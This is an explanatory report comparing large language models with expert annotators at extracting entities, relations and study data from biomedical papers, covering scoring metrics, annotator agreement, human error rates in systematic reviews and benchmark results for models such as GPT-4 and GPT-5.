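# How reliably large language models extract information from biomedical papers, compared with expert annotation

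## Extracting facts from papers and scoring the result

Biomedical information extraction converts statements in published papers into records with fixed fields, which a computer can search, count and combine. Trained people do this by hand, reading each paper and following written guidelines to record the drugs, genes, diseases, effects or trial results they find. Large language models, programs trained on enormous collections of text to predict what comes next, can now attempt the same work from written instructions. They are attractive mainly because there are so many papers to process. *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) reports that PubMed, the main public index of biomedical papers, gains more than 1.5 million new articles a year.

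Many of the extracted records end up in systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question by a fixed method. These reviews often end in a meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically. Reviewers can pool the results only after copying them from each paper into a common form. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical treatments, covers this step in its handbook. *Chapter 5* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) defines data as "any information about (or derived from) a study", from its methods and participants to its results and investigators.

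Other records go into curated databases such as the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), where curators with doctorates read toxicology papers and record how chemicals, genes, diseases and other biological effects are related. Each record includes the PubMed number of the source paper. In *Integrating AI-powered text mining from PubTator into the manual curation workflow*, Wiegers, Davis and colleagues (2025) give an example of how a program can combine records in this fixed form. If one paper links the drug sildenafil to higher expression of the gene ADIPOQ, and another links ADIPOQ to the treatment of myocardial ischaemia (a shortage of blood in the heart muscle), a program can join the two records and propose that sildenafil may affect the disease. This works only if both curators entered the gene under the same name.

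A knowledge graph applies this idea to a whole literature. Its nodes are entities, and its links are the relations between them. *DrugReX*, a system that proposes new uses for existing drugs, is based on a graph that its developers built from 30 million PubMed titles and abstracts and 5.6 million full-text articles. They used software for the extraction because no team of curators could read that much.

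### One abstract, four tasks

An invented abstract, in the form of an ordinary drug trial, can serve as the example throughout:

> We randomly assigned 120 adults to metformin (1,000 mg twice daily, n = 60) or placebo (n = 60). At 12 weeks, mean HbA1c had fallen by 1.1 percentage points (SD 0.8) in the metformin group and 0.2 points (SD 0.7) in the placebo group; at 24 weeks the falls were 1.4 (SD 0.9) and 0.3 (SD 0.8). Metformin suppressed gluconeogenesis and raised blood levels of heme oxygenase 1 (HO-1) in patients with type 2 diabetes. Six patients in the metformin group and two in the placebo group withdrew.

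HbA1c measures average blood sugar over the preceding months, SD is standard deviation, and gluconeogenesis is the body's production of new glucose.

Entity recognition means finding each entity mention, the exact stretch of text that names something such as a drug, gene or disease. Which types of entity count depends on the annotation guidelines. If they cover drugs, genes and proteins, diseases and biological processes, the third sentence of the abstract contains five mentions.

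Normalisation links each mention to its identifier in a standard database or vocabulary. For the five mentions the result looks like this:

| Entity mention | Type | Entry in the standard vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Drug | Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), D008687 |
| gluconeogenesis | Biological process | Gene Ontology, GO:0006094 |
| heme oxygenase 1 | Gene or protein | NCBI Gene, HMOX1 |
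| HO-1 | Gene or protein | NCBI Gene, HMOX1 |
| type 2 diabetes | Disease | MeSH, Diabetes Mellitus, Type 2 |

The number for metformin comes from the US National Library of Medicine's *Metformin MeSH Descriptor Data 2025* (2025). "Heme oxygenase 1" and "HO-1" refer to the same gene, whose official symbol resembles neither. Many genes have more names than that. Wiegers and colleagues list eleven spellings for the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, including AHR1A, Ahre and AH-receptor. One string can also match several entries. A CTD curator who types "BAK", the name in the paper, gets an error until they change it to "BAK1", because BAK is not a unique synonym.

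Relation extraction identifies the pairs of entities with a stated link, along with the type and direction of each link. The abstract yields "metformin increases HMOX1" and "metformin decreases gluconeogenesis". The labels come from the annotation scheme and can differ from ordinary usage. In BioRED, a widely used data set, a drug that treats a disease has a "negative correlation" with it, so metformin and type 2 diabetes form a negative pair. Zhao and Goto (2025), in *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?*, describe a model that labelled such a pair positive because the drug helped the patients.

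Systematic reviewers use "data extraction" to mean recording data items, which are fields about the study itself, such as its sample size or the result in one group. The results for HbA1c take up four rows.

| Group | Time | Patients randomised | Mean fall in HbA1c (percentage points) | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 12 weeks | 60 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Placebo | 12 weeks | 60 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Metformin | 24 weeks | 60 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
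| Placebo | 24 weeks | 60 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A figure like 1.4 is useful only if the reader knows which group, outcome and time it belongs to. Cochrane's checklist covers each combination of the three and includes the number of participants analysed, which may be smaller than the number randomised, and the reasons people withdrew. The abstract gives neither, so a reviewer would look for them in the full text and, if they were missing there too, write to the investigators. Unlike an entity mention, which belongs to a place in a text, a data item belongs to a study, and reviewers may have to piece that study together from several papers.

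### How a model produces an extraction

A prompted model is a large language model that does a task from written instructions, without training on labelled examples of that task. Its input, the prompt, holds the instructions, the passage from the paper and usually a description of the answer format. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again with the longer text. Epron, Coulet and Alam (2026), in *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, write the probability of a whole answer *y*, given a prompt *x*, as a product over its tokens:

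P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An extraction by such a model is therefore newly written text. For the sentence about heme oxygenase, it could be a plain list of names, a copy of the sentence with tags around each name, or a series of records such as `{"text": "HO-1", "type": "protein"}`. Epron and colleagues compare twelve formats, including one in which the model gives only the start and end of each mention as character positions. An ordinary program then reads the answer into a table, provided the model has kept to the format. In the basic procedure, the model can include names and numbers that don't occur in the paper and omit ones that do.

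Zero-shot prompting gives the model only instructions. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples, such as three other abstracts, each with its correct list of mentions. The examples affect only the current answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as activating knowledge from earlier training without changing the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training.

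Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters. Developers use many labelled examples of the task to adjust the parameters in small steps, so that the right answers become more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3 and much of this vocabulary, gives thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples as typical for fine-tuning, compared with 10 to 100 for a few-shot prompt. In biomedicine, labelling each example usually takes an expert's time, which explains much of the interest in doing without labelled examples.

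Before prompting became practical, researchers relied mostly on BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model that labels text rather than generating it. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) trained BERT further on PubMed abstracts and full-text articles, then fine-tuned it for each task. For entity recognition, their model computes the probability that each token begins a mention (B), continues one (I) or lies outside any mention (O). The correct labels for "with type 2 diabetes" are O, B, I, I. For relations, Lee and colleagues replaced the two entity names in a sentence with placeholders that show only their types, such as gene and disease, and the model classified the whole sentence.

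A BERT model of this sort can mislabel a word, but it cannot return a mention that is absent from the text. However, it needs a new labelled data set for every task, and its input limit is 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so software has to split a long paper into chunks. A modern prompted model can process a full paper at once.

### Scoring an extraction

To score an extraction, an evaluator compares it with a reference standard, the set of answers that experts have recorded for the same text. (Experts also disagree with one another, so the standard is not beyond dispute.) An item that appears in both is a true positive, or TP. An item that only the model returned is a false positive, FP, and an item that only the standard contains is a false negative, FN. Three measures follow:

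Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of target items that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. A model with perfect precision that finds only a fifth of the target items has an F1 of 0.33, while its ordinary average would be 0.6.

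The evaluator must also settle what counts as the same item. *Identifying and Extracting Rare Diseases and Their Phenotypes with Large Language Models* contains the usual pair of definitions. Under exact matching, the two mentions must have the same type, the same first character and the same last character. Under relaxed matching they must have the same type and overlap somewhere. Suppose a model returns five mentions for the third sentence of the metformin abstract:

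| Reference standard | Model's answer | Exact matching | Relaxed matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Metformin | Right | Right |
| heme oxygenase 1 | heme oxygenase 1 | Right | Right |
| HO-1 | HO-1 | Right | Right |
| type 2 diabetes | diabetes | Wrong | Right |
| gluconeogenesis | (none) | Missed | Missed |
| (none) | blood levels | Spurious | Spurious |

Exact matching gives 3 true positives among 5 returned mentions and 5 reference mentions, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. Relaxed matching gives 4 true positives for the same output, which raises F1 to 0.8. Under exact matching, returning "diabetes" instead of "type 2 diabetes" counts as both a false positive and a false negative.

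Whether that is too harsh depends on how the output will be used. *Various criteria in the evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* (Tsai, Wu and colleagues, 2006) gives the example "IL-2 activates p21ras proteins", where an expert marks "p21ras proteins" and a program marks "p21ras". For someone who wants to know which protein acts on which, "p21ras" is enough. The paper describes several rules between the two extremes, such as right match, which requires only that the two mentions end at the same place. "Diabetes" would pass that rule, yet it is a worse mistake than "p21ras", because normalisation would map it to the general entry for diabetes and lose the type. An F1 for entity recognition is therefore hard to interpret unless the matching rule is reported with it.

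Scoring relations also requires choosing how to combine results across types, because some types are far more common than others. In the test set that Mraz and colleagues used, "association" occurs 2,759 times and "conversion", the change of one chemical into another, 13 times. Micro-F1 pools all instances, so the common types dominate the score. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual types, so the 13 conversions count as much as the 2,759 associations.

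Data items have their fields fixed in advance, and for them evaluators often report accuracy:

Accuracy = fields without error / all fields

The formula does not define an error. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, count a descriptive field, such as a trial's eligibility criteria, as error-free if at least about 80% of the information is correct, but allow no errors in outcome numbers. An accuracy of 90% would thus mean something different for each kind of field, even within one study.

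### Four kinds of error

An extraction can fail in four ways, which the metformin abstract can illustrate.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An item is in the paper but missing from the extraction | The record shows no withdrawals, though eight patients withdrew |
| Wrong value | The extraction gives the right item a value that differs from the paper's | The 24-week fall of 1.4 points appears as 4.1 |
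| Misattribution | A correct value stands under the wrong group, dose, time or condition | The 24-week fall of 1.4 points appears as the 12-week result |
| Fabrication | The paper does not support the item | The record contains a p-value, though the abstract has none |

An omission lowers recall but not precision, while a fabricated item lowers precision. A wrong value or a misattribution lowers both, because the model has returned a false entry and missed the true one. Some of these errors are also harder for a checker to find. Searching the paper for each extracted number would expose the 4.1 and the invented p-value, but not the misplaced 1.4, which does appear in the text.

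Published evaluations classify errors differently, and Oami and colleagues note that no standard framework exists. They use a single category, "incorrect data", for wrong values and for values from the wrong group, outcome or time point. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) counts everything that is neither correct nor missing as "hallucinated". In one of its examples, a model gave the share of men as 10%, the figure for the whole trial, instead of 5%, the figure for the treatment group. By the definitions above, this is a misattribution. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* separates misattributions from hallucinations, and gives the example of a baseline sample size that the model reported as the sample size at follow-up. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) also separates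 them, with a "wrong pairing" class for errors such as swapping the values of two materials. A hallucination rate from one evaluation may therefore include errors that another leaves out.

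## How reliable expert annotation is

Precision, recall and accuracy are calculated as if the reference standard were correct, but the experts who create it miss mentions, miscopy numbers and read the same sentence differently. How often this happens affects how to interpret a model's score and gives the human error rate that people cite when they defend or criticise models.

### Making a reference standard

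Expert annotation usually produces a corpus, a set of annotated texts. The work starts with written guidelines, because even a familiar word such as "disease" has no agreed boundary. *An improved corpus of disease mentions in PubMed citations* (Islamaj Doğan and Lu, 2012) describes the NCBI Disease corpus, for which annotators marked the diseases in 793 PubMed abstracts. They were to include injuries and symptoms such as back pain, leave out general words such as "syndrome" on their own, and mark the shortest stretch of text that still gave the most specific form of the disease. An annotator following this rule marks all of "insulin-dependent diabetes mellitus", not just "diabetes", and keeps "Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy" in one piece, because "Duchenne" alone does not name a disease.

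A first draft of such rules usually misses some cases, so annotators practise on a sample and the team then revises the guidelines. The NCBI annotators practised on 20 abstracts. The two annotators in *Enhancing Biomedical Relation Extraction with Directionality* (2025), who marked which entity in a relation acts on the other, practised on 50 and turned their disagreements into new rules. BioCreative, a series of public evaluations of biomedical text mining, had reached version 6.0 of its guidelines for ChemProt, a corpus of links between chemicals and proteins, by August 2017 (*Annotation manual of CHEMPROT interactions*, 2017). The curators of ChemProt's larger successor used the same guidelines, which the team had refined by comparing different curators' results on sample documents (*Overview of DrugProt task at BioCreative VII*).

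Two people then annotate each text independently, and someone settles their differences, a step called adjudication. *BioCreative V CDR task corpus* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure for BC5CDR, a set of 1,500 abstracts annotated with chemicals, diseases and the links between them. Four indexers with medical training, who normally assigned MeSH terms, annotated the entities. Two worked on each abstract, and a senior annotator decided wherever they differed. The NCBI team first gave each pair of annotators a summary of their differences. The annotators revised their own work, then met to resolve what remained. Finally, one author checked the whole corpus to make sure that the same phrase had the same annotation everywhere.

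Adjudication cannot catch a mention that both annotators overlooked, because nobody brings it up for a decision. If each annotator independently misses 5% of mentions, both will miss one in 400. The real rate is probably higher, because tired readers are likely to skip the same mentions.

### Errors and disagreements

When two annotators differ, one of them may have made an error, giving an answer that conflicts with the paper. Or they may have a disagreement, where the paper or the guidelines allow both answers. In the metformin trial, a reviewer who enters the 24-week fall as 4.1 points has made an error. If one reviewer enters 60 metformin patients at 24 weeks, the number randomised, and another enters 54 after subtracting the six who withdrew, they have a disagreement. Both entries are consistent with the abstract, so reviewers would need a rule in the guidelines to choose between them.

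About half of the differences between BC5CDR's annotators were mentions that one of them had missed. Others were harder to classify as errors. One title contains the phrase "rosaceiform dermatitis", and Li and colleagues found it difficult to judge whether to annotate it as rosacea or as plain dermatitis. For "infection with hemorrhagic fever viruses", one annotator chose the general entry for viral haemorrhagic fevers and the other recorded that the vocabulary had no match. The adjudicator chose the general entry, which became the only answer accepted as correct.

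Adjudicated annotations like these partly reflect conventions, which a corpus may not apply consistently. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su paid online workers without specialist training to reannotate the NCBI abstracts and examined where they disagreed with the experts. In one sentence, 13 of 15 workers marked "febrile convulsions", which the expert standard omits, although it includes "benign familial infantile convulsions" in another abstract. In another sentence, 11 of 15 marked "X-linked recessive Lesch-Nyhan syndrome" where the experts had marked only "Lesch-Nyhan syndrome", although elsewhere the experts often included "X-linked" and "recessive" in the name. Good and colleagues consider the experts' decisions defensible. A model that agreed with the workers would still be marked wrong in both cases.

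Differences between systematic reviews also include both errors and defensible choices. Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler (2013), in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared three reviews of total and partial hip replacement that had used the same trials. For each of three outcomes, they compared the event counts and group sizes, 24 numbers in most cases, and checked any differences against the trial reports. They counted a number as an error if it matched nothing the trial had reported, and as a difference of "selection" if it was one of several defensible choices. Errors affected 8% to 17% of the numbers, and selection 8% to 42%. One selection difference came from a trial in which three patients in the partial-replacement group had had a second operation and three more were waiting for one. One review recorded 3 of 41 and the other two recorded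 6 of 41. In an example of an error, one review had swapped the sizes of two groups, 91 and 89.

Errors can account for only a small share of the differences between data extracted by experienced teams. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated the main analysis of ten published reviews without first seeing the results. They found 27 differences in the data extracted from the 40 trial reports used in both the original and repeated analyses. Nine were trivial effects of the software, seven came from reading values off plots, and seven arose because the original review had not stated which of several results to use. Three were errors by the original reviewers, and one remained unexplained.

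### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same answer. It flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator answered at random while keeping their own rate of yes and no answers. Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 200 sentences states a relation.

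| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| First annotator: no | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 170 of the 200 sentences, or 85%. Each says yes 80% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. If each annotator had said yes to half of the sentences, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

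Hamilton and colleagues disagreed with the original reviewers on whether to include 13 of 185 articles, which is 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.82. They use a common scale that rates a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and anything above 0.80 as almost perfect.

Kappa needs a count of the items to which both annotators said no, and for entity mentions no natural count exists. An abstract of 250 words contains 31,375 stretches of consecutive words, and nobody goes through them one by one deciding that they are not diseases. Corpus builders therefore often use F1. *A tree-based corpus annotated with Cyber-Syndrome, symptoms, and acupoints* sets out the method: take one annotator's mentions as the standard and score the other's against them. If both marked *a* mentions, only the first marked *b* and only the second marked *c*, then

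F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Swapping the annotators exchanges precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. F1 is also close to the kappa one would get by counting all those unmarked stretches. With *d* for the stretches that neither annotator marked, kappa can be written as

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

As *d* grows, the terms without it cease to matter, and the fraction approaches 2a / (2a + b + c).

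Some teams instead report the Jaccard score, a / (a + b + c). It counts each shared mention once rather than twice, so it is lower than F1 for the same annotations. A Jaccard score of J corresponds to an F1 of 2J / (1 + J).

### Agreement in the main corpora

| Corpus | What the annotators recorded | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | Diseases, with identifiers | 87.5% Jaccard (F1 of 93.3%) |
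| BC5CDR | Chemicals, with identifiers | 96.1% Jaccard (F1 of 98.0%) |
| NCBI Disease | Diseases | 87.5% |
| BioRED | Entities | 97.0% |
| BioRED | Relations | 77.9% |
| BioRED | Whether a relation is a new finding | 85.0% |

The F1 values in brackets were converted using the formula above. The NCBI figure comes from *DNorm*, a paper on software for normalising disease names. Islamaj Doğan and Lu give only a lower bound, more than 80% on the exact text after their annotators' second pass. The BioRED figures are from *BioRED* (2022). ChemProt is missing because no comparable figure was available.

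There is also no agreement figure for BC5CDR's relations, because Li and colleagues did not measure it. *Chemical-induced disease relation extraction via convolutional neural network* uses the 77% agreement that CTD's curators reached on links between chemicals and genes as a substitute, and notes that a formal assessment is still needed.

Experts agree more on names than on the relations between them. More than half of BioRED's relations have the loose label "association", which may leave annotators more room to differ. Agreement dropped more steeply from names to relations in *RCorp*, a corpus of Chinese abstracts, where F1 was 88.3% for chemicals, 79.1% for diseases and 38.2% for the relation "chemical induces disease". Ignoring differences in identifiers raised the relation F1 to 62.8%, so much of the disagreement over relations was about which vocabulary entry to choose.

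These agreement scores can mislead when they are compared with scores on a different measure, or when annotators worked from software suggestions. The best program in the 2015 BioCreative challenge scored an F1 of 86.5% on diseases in BC5CDR's test set. The annotators' Jaccard score of 88.8% is equivalent to an F1 of 94%, so the program trailed them by more than seven points, not the two points between the raw scores. Annotators of both BC5CDR and the NCBI corpus worked from automatic suggestions. The NCBI annotators did not defer to these, and kept 1,750 of 3,295 unchanged. In *Text-mining-assisted biocuration workflows in Argo*, three curators agreed with one another at 76% to 82% when they annotated by hand. When they corrected automatic output, agreement rose to 92% for one pair and fell to 56% and 57% for the other two. The pair at 92% had mostly accepted what the software proposed,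 so their score reflects that as much as any shared judgement.

### Error rates in systematic reviews

The most frequently quoted error rate for extracting data items is "up to 50%", from the abstract of *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017). Mathes and colleagues found six studies of human extraction, and the 50% comes from one by Jones and colleagues, in which a statistician checked the data in a set of Cochrane reviews. It is the share of reviews that contained an error, and the share of wrong items must have been far smaller. Even the 50% is uncertain, since Carroll and colleagues give the same study's result as 20 of 34 reviews, or 59%.

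Gøtzsche and colleagues re-extracted data from two trials in each of 27 meta-analyses and recalculated the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' means in units of standard deviation. They counted a deviation of more than 0.1 as an error. Horton and colleagues gave the same extraction task to people with different amounts of experience and counted wrong and missing items.

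A larger, later study, *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), checked data from 201 reviews of side effects and other harms against the original sources. The reviews contained 829 meta-analyses with 10,386 trial entries. Each entry gave the number of patients with the event and the total number of patients for each of two groups. Of these entries, 1,762 (17.0%) did not match the sources and were counted as errors.

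| Study | What counted as an error | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Any data-handling mistake | Review | 50% or 59% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | Standardised mean difference off by more than 0.1 in at least one of two trials | Meta-analysis | 63% |
| Horton and colleagues | Wrong or missing item | Item | 24% to 26% (medians) |
| Carroll and colleagues | Number that matches nothing in the trial report | Number | 8% to 17% |
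| Xu and colleagues | Any mismatch with the original sources | Trial entry | 17.0% |

The error rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the definition of an error. The 1,762 errors that Xu and colleagues found affected 17% of the trial entries, 67% of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews. A writer could accurately quote any of these figures, and the choice would make human reviewers look careful or careless.

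Not all of the 1,762 are errors in the sense that the paper contradicts them. Xu and colleagues sorted them into five types:

| Type | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 867 | The number was wrong, often through a typing mistake or the use of another outcome's figure |
| Ambiguous | 526 | The sources did not show where the number came from, so it might be right |
| Zero assumption | 221 | The trial did not report the outcome, and the reviewers entered zero |
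| Misidentification | 115 | The reviewers included a trial wrongly, left one out or counted one twice |
| Mismatching | 33 | The numbers were right but stood under the wrong group |

In one numerical error, a review recorded 482 patients with heart failure in a trial that had 68. In fact, 482 was the number who had stopped treatment because of side effects, so the error is a misattribution in this report's terms. Numerical and mismatching errors, the two types in which the entry plainly conflicts with the source, total 900, or 8.7% of entries. Adding the assumed zeros, which are a kind of fabrication, brings the rate to 10.8%. The remaining 6.2 points of the overall error rate are entries that nobody could trace and errors in choosing trials.

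Hamilton and colleagues compare a share of differences with a share of entries when they describe their own result, three errors among 27 differences (11%), as consistent with the 17%. Three errors in 40 trial reports, or 7.5%, would be the closer comparison, and it is near the stricter 8.7%.

Experience barely changed the error rate in Horton and colleagues' study, although beginners took longer. A second extractor seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. In a comparison by Buscemi and colleagues, which Mathes and colleagues also cover, two reviewers working independently made fewer errors than one reviewer whose work a second person checked, but they took 49 minutes longer on average. Yet 83% of the reviews that Xu and colleagues examined reported two extractors, and those reviews had about the same odds of containing errors as the others (odds ratio 0.9, confidence interval 0.3 to 2.5,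 so a large effect in either direction is possible). *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) is both the title and the conclusion of a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students. Even careful people make some mistakes in simple copying. Xu and colleagues found error rates between 0.5% and 5.4% among their own four extractors.

### Agreement as a ceiling for models

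A model can score above 78% on relations even if experts agree on only 78% of them, because agreement compares two fallible people with each other, while a model's score compares its output with the adjudicated standard.

If two annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, they agree 82% of the time, because both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. If an adjudicator then resolves every disagreement correctly, only the shared mistakes remain, and the resulting standard is 99% correct. A model with 95% accuracy would score about 94% against that standard, twelve points above the annotators' agreement with each other. Good and colleagues also found that combining annotations made them more accurate. Their average online worker had an F1 of 0.76 against the expert standard, but keeping only the mentions marked by at least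 six of 15 workers raised the F1 to 0.87.

The quality of the reference standard, including its conventions, limits a model's score. A fine-tuned model can learn an adjudicator's habits and score above the annotators' agreement with each other without reading any better than they do. A prompted model has only the rules in its instructions, so it will lose points on cases like "febrile convulsions" even if it interprets the text correctly. Low agreement between annotators is therefore a reason to check a model's apparent errors individually before counting them, but it doesn't account for all of them.

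### Human error as an excuse for models

A model with the same published error rate as human reviewers isn't necessarily as accurate, partly because the human rate counts whole trial entries, while evaluators of models usually count single fields. Reviewers get about 17% of trial entries wrong. A model that gets 10% of numbers wrong, with independent mistakes, would make errors in 34% of entries with four numbers each, twice the human rate. To match the 17%, it would have to get no more than about 4.5% of numbers wrong, and to match the stricter human rate of 8.7%, no more than about 2.2%.

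The human error rates from published reviews reflect mistakes that remained after, in most cases, a second person had been involved, so they should be compared with a model's output after checking. Raw model output is more comparable to the work of Horton and colleagues' single extractors, who had about a quarter of the items wrong or missing. Two hundred review teams will also misread a vague instruction in different ways, whereas one model may repeat the same misreading in every review that relies on it.

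No one chose the human error rate as an acceptable level. Xu and colleagues presented the rate they found as a serious problem and called for guidelines to reduce it. Still, human error shows that requiring flawless extraction would hold models to a standard reviewers have never met. In a fair test, people and models extract the same fields from the same papers, and the same definition of an error applies to both.

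### Who should set the standard

Such a test still needs someone to decide which answers are right, and people disagree about how to do this for AI-assisted reviews. In an AJMC interview clip, *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Tulane University professor Lizheng Shi proposes judging the process rather than only the result. Shi points out that the field already tolerates some error when people do all the work, and suggests that a transparent, well-documented process could itself serve as the gold standard.

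Seven of the 27 differences that Hamilton and colleagues reported came from reviews that had not stated which result to extract. Without a record of that choice, an outsider cannot tell an error from a defensible selection, which is why Carroll and colleagues asked reviewers to record their choices. Scoring an AI-assisted review against an earlier published one has the same weakness. If the model counted six second operations and the earlier reviewers had counted three, the model would be marked wrong even if its count was defensible.

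A documented process can still produce wrong numbers. Most of the reviews in Xu and colleagues' sample reported using the recommended two extractors, but 85% of the whole sample contained at least one mismatch with the sources. Documentation lets others check a review, but someone still has to do it. Carroll and colleagues used their own review as the nominal standard for comparing the other two. Where the reviews differed, they went back to the trial reports, which they regarded as the real standard.

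## Finding and identifying entity names

In entity recognition, prompted models are good at choosing the type of a name but much worse at finding the names that annotators marked. When they normalise names by writing vocabulary identifiers from memory, some of the identifiers do not exist.

### Why names are hard to mark

Many names have more than one reasonable boundary. GENIA, a corpus of PubMed abstracts, contains the sentence "We have tested several subregions of the DR enhancer B domain." The annotators marked two stretches of DNA, "DR enhancer" and "B domain". Returning "DR enhancer B domain" as one stretch of DNA would be a sensible answer, since the B domain is part of the enhancer. Exact matching would nevertheless count it as one false positive and two false negatives. DiFiNet, a recogniser trained on this corpus, did join the four words, as Lv, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A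 Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models*, report. (It also labelled them as RNA.)

Names can also contain other names. In GENIA, annotators marked "IL-5 promoter/enhancer-luciferase gene construct" as a DNA name and, inside it, IL-5 and luciferase as proteins. A recogniser that gives each token a single B, I or O label cannot record both levels, but a model that writes a list of names can. Names interrupted by other words are harder, such as "Duchenne muscular dystrophy" in "Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy". Epron and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and, with the best output formats, nested names scored less than 0.1 below ordinary ones. Interrupted names scored at least 0.38 below ordinary ones in every format.

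Abbreviations make both the type and the identity of an entity uncertain. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* that "AP2" can be a gene, a chemical or a cell line. One condition can also have many names, and they cite a count of 763 terms for Long COVID. A paper usually spells out an abbreviation only once, so a program that reads a few sentences at a time may miss the full form. *LongBEL* (2026), which describes a system that uses the whole document, gives the example of a model given only the nearby text that linked "PET" to petechial haemorrhage (pinpoint bleeding).

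Some correct labels depend on annotation conventions that the text does not reveal. AnatEM, a corpus of anatomical terms, labels "lung tumors" as anatomy. One of Epron and colleagues' models labeled such terms as diseases, which they accept as semantically correct, and its recall on AnatEM in that configuration was 3%. The RareDis corpus separates rare diseases from other diseases by how common they are, and signs from symptoms by whether anyone but the patient can observe them. Xi, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition*, included these definitions in the prompt for GPT-4o.

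### Scores on the standard corpora

Chen and colleagues published the main benchmark of prompted models on biomedical text in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the open model LLaMA 2, and PMC LLaMA, a version of LLaMA further trained on biomedical papers. The 12 data sets covered entity recognition, relation extraction, document classification, question answering, summarisation and simplification. They compared the prompted models with the best published results from smaller models fine-tuned for each task. The fine-tuned models averaged 0.65 across the 12 data sets, while GPT-4, the best prompted model, averaged 0.49 with five examples. GPT-4 scored higher than the fine-tuned models on both question-answering sets, where it can draw on general medical knowledge, but much lower on extraction.

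A year later, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, repeated the test with GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They gave each model zero, one or five fixed examples from the training data. They kept Chen and colleagues' task definitions and reused the older models' scores rather than rerunning those models. The table shows F1 with five examples for chemicals in BC5CDR and diseases in the NCBI corpus.

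| Model | Chemicals | Diseases |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (13 billion parameters) | 0.553 | 0.485 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.723 | 0.431 |
| GPT-4 | 0.798 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5 | 0.874 | 0.691 |
| Best trained system | 0.950 | 0.909 |

GPT-5 came closer to the trained systems than GPT-4 but still scored below them. It trailed by 7.6 points on chemicals and 21.8 on diseases, compared with 11.7 and 27.0 for the best GPT-4 prompt. On relations, GPT-5 improved the results on ChemProt and scored about the same as GPT-4o on a corpus of drug interactions (0.786 and 0.787).

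BC5CDR's annotators also agreed less on disease names than on chemical names, and trained recognisers score lower on disease names. Disease names more often contain ordinary words, such as "recessive" or "familial", that an annotator could include or leave out.

The wording of the prompt also affects these scores. Lv and colleagues ran GPT-4 without examples on the same two corpora and got 0.764 for chemicals and 0.527 for diseases, compared with 0.799 and 0.583 in Chen and colleagues' test. Differences of three to six points between two prompted models may therefore come from the prompts. The gap between prompted models and trained systems is too large for prompt wording to explain. On BioRED, Lv and colleagues measured 0.584 for GPT-4 and 0.589 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, while trained BERT models scored between 0.88 and 0.91.

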